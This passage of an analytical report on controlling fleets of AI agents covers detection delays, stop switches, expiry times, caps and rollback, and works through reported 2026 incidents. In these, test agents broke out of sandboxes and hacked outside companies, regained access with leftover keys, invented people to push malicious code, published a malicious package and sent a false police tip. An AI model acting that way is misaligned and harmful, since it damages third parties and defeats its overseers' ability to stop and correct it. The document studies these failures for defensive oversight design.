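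Controllers of an AI system have no measure as good as the inflation rate is for central bankers. A monitor's coverage, for instance, does not show how many bad actions get through. A company could give its five controllers a target closer to a central banker's, such as catching nine in ten of the faults that outside testers plant in the fleet's work, and let the testers publish the results. It would also need to keep looking for harms that the target does not measure. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, inflation stayed fairly low and stable while banks took on dangerous debts.

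### How far the comparison reaches

The six cases can show that something is possible and sometimes how it happened, but not how often it happens. The Page case, for example, disproves the claim that several judges will always catch a misleading application, but it does not show what share of applications are misleading. Even if the six bodies were a random sample and three had failed, the true failure rate could be between about 12% and 88%.

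These cases are not a random sample. People investigate oversight bodies after a scandal, and a body that works by discouraging bad proposals leaves little evidence, because nobody records an application that the FBI decided not to write. The examples from technology companies are also recent, and most involve people who knew that journalists were watching them. The comparison probably makes oversight bodies look more dramatic than they usually are, and may make them look less effective.

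The bodies also have less work than the five controllers would. The surveillance court's 257 proposed applications come to about five a week, shared among eleven judges. People at Anthropic reviewed about ten times as many cases a week, and the example fleet would take 24,000 irreversible actions a day. Methods that depend on a judge reading each case closely can help the five only with their most important decisions.

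Those who oversee AI have some advantages. Horowitz's office needed a large investigation to reconstruct what FBI employees had known, whereas software can log everything an AI agent reads and writes. Testers can also put a copy of an agent in the same situation a thousand times with small changes. No court could have tested the FBI with a thousand versions of the Page case to learn how often it left out inconvenient facts. But the threat of prosecution, which gives an FBI lawyer a reason not to alter an email, does not deter an AI agent.

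OpenAI's employees could reverse the board's decision because the company needed their work. If agents did most of that work, the staff would have less power to reverse a decision by threatening to leave, and a board that wanted to stop a reckless chief executive might succeed where the 2023 board failed. But as in an AI-enabled coup, a chief executive who controlled the agents could ignore the staff too. Automation would therefore make it matter more who has formal authority over the agents and whether the agents would obey a board that had just dismissed the person who usually gives them orders.

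## Whether the controllers can stop or correct the system in time

Even agents that would obey a stop order have to receive it before the harm is done. The controllers must notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do, send the order, confirm that every agent obeyed, and repair the damage. Suppose the instruction to delete accounts unused for 90 days has gone out at the hypothetical company, and the fleet is deleting the accounts of 40 seasonal businesses every hour.

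| Step | Time taken | Accounts wrongly deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | 20 hours | 800 |
| Diagnose the cause | 3 hours | 120 |
| Decide to stop | 1 hour | 40 |
| Send the order | 30 minutes | 20 |
| Confirm that every agent obeyed | 5 hours | 10 |
| Total | 29.5 hours | 990 |

The damage at each step is the time it takes multiplied by the rate of harmful actions. The rate falls to two an hour in the confirmation step because only 5% of the agents are still running. If staff can restore 30 accounts an hour, the repair takes another 33 hours.

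An instant stop button would save 20 accounts, while noticing the problem in half the time would save 400. The controllers could also stop the fleet before diagnosing the problem, which would save 120 accounts but halt useful work at every false alarm.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to their test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists several earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm about activity inside the research network. Staff traced it to the test, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

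On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out an internal software store, staff found that agents had taken control of it. The staff shut the store down, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement. Tests resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

Stopping the test in June would have caused little disruption, since no customer depended on it. Diagnosing the problem was harder. Agents had been using the store since May to leave each other messages, and one team at OpenAI had noticed this, but in early July the leaders responsible for responding to incidents still did not know how significant it was. The company could stop the agents without knowing what they were doing, but it needed to understand that before it could restart them safely.

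The agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face detected the intrusion with its own AI models, according to Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI stopped the test because of an alert about other activity inside its own network. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, six days after the intrusion ended, and staff began stopping the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored passwords and other secrets, and at 17:34 they solved a task they had been set. OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July.

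Fortune (2026) reports that the agents took about 17,600 actions against Hugging Face between 9 and 13 July, or roughly 150 an hour. At that rate, a delay of five and a half hours allows about 800 actions. Most of the actions failed, but the failures helped the agents find a way in, so a monitor that counted only successful attacks would have underestimated the danger.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, stopped its agents much faster once it had noticed a problem. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking test, with internet access deliberately switched on and some of the developers' safeguards switched off. Agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions in nine of its 43 runs, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the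 UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms.

The behaviour began on 25 July. On 28 July the institute's general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff ended every run within an hour of the alert. But in the most serious attempt, an agent had tried to add malicious code to a public software project and had invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. That attempt failed because the maintainer, who was outside the institute, refused. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

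After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own past test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the three cases Anthropic found in which Claude models had got into real organisations' systems, the earliest in April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and had identified all three cases by the next day. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

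The review missed a fourth case, from January. Anthropic did not find it until August, when the records of it were about seven months old. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as severe, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026).

In October Anthropic disclosed more cases, some involving US government websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) calls their real-world impact minimal. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Its instructions forbade actions such as creating accounts and buying things, but did not mention submitting forms.

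The police learned of the tip on 7 October, 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". A stop button would not have helped, because nobody knew it was needed.

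In all these incidents, noticing the problem took much longer than stopping it. The comparison is somewhat skewed, since companies seldom publish a report about an action that a monitor blocked at once. But it suggests that the controllers should put more resources into detecting problems than into a faster way to stop the system.

OpenAI has since set its monitors a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, which reverses the burden of proof that applied on 27 June. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, it expanded that monitoring after learning what the agents had done, so the estimate benefits from hindsight.

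### Ways to stop agents

One way to stop a fleet of agents is for each orchestrator to pass the order to the agents it started. But a single message lost near the top can leave thousands of agents running. Engineers call a process that outlives the one that started it an orphan, and an orphaned agent is easy to overlook because nobody is waiting for its results.

The controllers can avoid lost messages by contacting every agent directly, but they need a complete list of agents to do so. OpenAI's staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down all work by the family of research models behind most of the intrusion. On 29 July they found one more version still running, with little traffic. So it took them ten days from the alert to confirm that everything had stopped.

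Expiry times stop agents that orders do not reach. Each agent gets permission to work for, say, an hour, and a central service renews it. If the controllers stop the renewals, every agent that depends on renewal stops within the hour, including orphans. For 50,000 agents, the service would issue about 14 renewals a second, which is easy for a computer. But an automatic service will also renew the permissions of misbehaving agents until somebody notices them. And if the service breaks down for an hour, the whole fleet stops.

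Caps reduce the rate of harm rather than the delay in stopping it. If the company had limited the fleet to ten account deletions an hour, it would have lost at most 295 accounts in the 29.5 hours, instead of 990. A cap on the number of agents matters even more if agents can start other agents, because when the number of misbehaving agents doubles every hour, each extra hour of delay roughly doubles the damage. Caps also slow legitimate work and do not help against an action that is disastrous the first time, such as publishing the customer list.

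Controllers can also revoke the credentials that agents use to log in to other systems, but this works only if the agents cannot get new ones. On 19 July, agents based on a different OpenAI model found secret keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain administrator access. Staff later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. The agents had also used credentials belonging to Hugging Face and its customers, which OpenAI could not revoke.

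Rollback returns a system to an earlier state. In February, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was learning to please its graders in ways the company did not want. It discarded three days of training and resumed from an earlier copy of the model (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The loss was small because Anthropic noticed quickly. If it had noticed only after three months, it would have had to choose between discarding three months of training and trying to correct the existing model.

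A hurried rollback can also make things worse. In 2012, faulty software at the American trading firm Knight Capital sent many unintended orders, which cost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission, staff tried to fix the problem by removing new code from seven servers where it was working properly. Those servers then began running the faulty old code too.

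The fastest method stops an action before it happens. After the July incidents, Anthropic built a monitor that checks for agents trying to break out of a test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. It blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. There is almost no delay for anything the monitor recognises, and the controllers diagnose the problem afterwards. Anthropic used a modified version in training, because a model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it may learn to evade the monitor.

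An agent can also stop itself. In one of Anthropic's three cases, a research model ended its attack after concluding that it had broken into a real company's system. Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, recognised in four runs that its target was real but carried on. Anthropic thinks newer models may respond better, but warns against drawing conclusions from so few cases. Its October report gives some reason for doubt, since in most of the behaviour it describes, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

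### What a central switch cannot reach

AISI ended all its runs within an hour, but the accounts and files its agents had created on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, were still there. One agent had left instructions for reusing them, and later agents had found and followed the instructions. AISI needed GitHub's help to remove what remained. The five controllers could likewise stop every agent they own and still leave messages, scheduled jobs or rented computers active on other companies' systems.

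Some actions cannot be undone. In another of Anthropic's cases, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, believing that the registry was part of a simulation. The package was available for about an hour before the registry's own security system removed it, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Stopping Claude a minute after it published the package would not have prevented those downloads. Removing the package also did not recover what it had already sent out, which included a security company's credentials. The company could replace the credentials but could not take back anything that Claude had already read with them.

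Controllers can prevent some of this by delaying irreversible actions. If the company marked accounts for deletion and erased them only after 30 days, it could restore all 990 with little effort. A message or a payment is harder to delay, because waiting may defeat its purpose.

Stopping a system is much harder when its agents have many owners, because each owner can directly stop only their own agents. Agreed rules may bind owners who share an environment, but the open internet has no central authority, as Reid and colleagues point out, so controllers there depend on other people's cooperation.

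That cooperation takes time. Suppose that 100 owners each have an independent 90% chance of stopping their agents within an hour of a request. The chance that all of them do so is about 1 in 38,000, and on average ten owners' agents are still running after the hour. Even contacting people can be slow. Anthropic identified its three cases on a Friday and sent notices to the affected organisations on the Monday. By Thursday, when it published its report, it had reached only two of the three.

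A regulator could order every owner to stop their agents, but it would need to know which agents were involved and who owned them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the European Union's arrangements for intermittent oversight do not give regulators suitable tools for intervening in agents' actions. They also point out that the EU divides enforcement between national authorities and its AI Office, which could delay an intervention. A market's shared rules could help by admitting only agents with expiry times. If the market's operator stopped renewing permissions, the agents would lose access without each owner having to act, though the agents could still work elsewhere.

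### When stopping costs too much

Controllers may have a working off switch but be unwilling to use it because of what a stop would cost. Suppose a real problem does $5 million of harm an hour, and stopping the fleet costs $100,000 an hour in lost work. Stopping is worthwhile if the chance that an alarm is real exceeds 100,000/5,000,000, or 2%. If the fleet later runs hospital bookings and card payments for much of a country, a stop might cost $4 million an hour. The controllers would then need to be more than 80% sure the alarm was real, and they might not be that sure until much of the harm had happened.

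A faulty fleet could probably do more harm as it became more important, which would lower the threshold again. But the controllers would still feel pressure not to stop it. A stop would immediately cancel appointments and payments, and the public would know whom to blame. The harm it prevented might never become visible, so a controller who was right to stop the fleet could seem to have panicked. Requiring several controllers to agree would add to the delay.

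Dependence on the system may also become harder to reverse. If a hospital replaces its booking staff with agents, shutting the agents down would also stop any work that nobody remembers how to do by hand. Companies have little reason to keep spare staff for a shutdown that may never come, particularly if their competitors keep none.

The best reply is that controllers rarely need to stop everything. If they could pause only the 2% of agents that might have caused the alarm, and the cost fell in proportion, the pause would cost $80,000 an hour and be worthwhile at a probability of 1.6%. If the paused group had only an even chance of including the faulty agents, the threshold would be 3.2%, still far below the 80% for a full pause. This holds only if the other 98% can keep working without the paused agents, so a company would have to design its fleet to allow that.

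A partial stop can also remove one ability from every agent. Bot Mutiny reports that after its October findings, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would "reliably catch behaviors like these". The evaluations could otherwise continue. OpenAI is developing tools to halt tests by type of agent or task, which would let staff pause a suspect group without first finding each agent in it.

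Some evidence suggests that a company can sustain partial pauses. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its model-training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. After the July incidents, it paused higher-risk training tasks for several weeks, then resumed most training but kept some of those tasks paused. A security effort that began in April took about 150 engineers away from product work and halted most new features. Anthropic did not publish what any of this cost. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training and releases, but neither was stopping.

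These pauses mostly affected the company's own research and future products. Idle training runs didn't interrupt services that people rely on every day, such as card payments, so the pauses provide little evidence about stopping such a service.

Computer engineers have better evidence about rehearsals. In the early 2010s, Netflix began using a program called Chaos Monkey to shut down its own servers at random during working hours, which forced its engineers to build services that could survive the loss. In September 2014, Amazon had to restart many of the servers it rented to customers because of an urgent security flaw. Netflix reported that 218 of its more than 2,700 database servers restarted and 22 of those failed to come back, but that it had no downtime.

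Netflix could lose 22 servers because others held the same data and could take over. Replacing agents would not work if the fault were in the model they all used, because the replacements would have the same fault. A company would need a different model in reserve, or people who still knew how to do the most important work. It could test whether they were ready by regularly stopping a tenth of the fleet without warning. It would also learn which services failed and how many agents kept running.

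Drills with agents that obey do not show how long it would take to stop agents that evade control. Anthropic asks outside testers to have a model try to break out of its test environment, under close supervision, before an evaluation begins. The five controllers could run a similar test in an isolated copy of the fleet by telling a few agents to ignore the stop order and timing how long their staff take to find them all.
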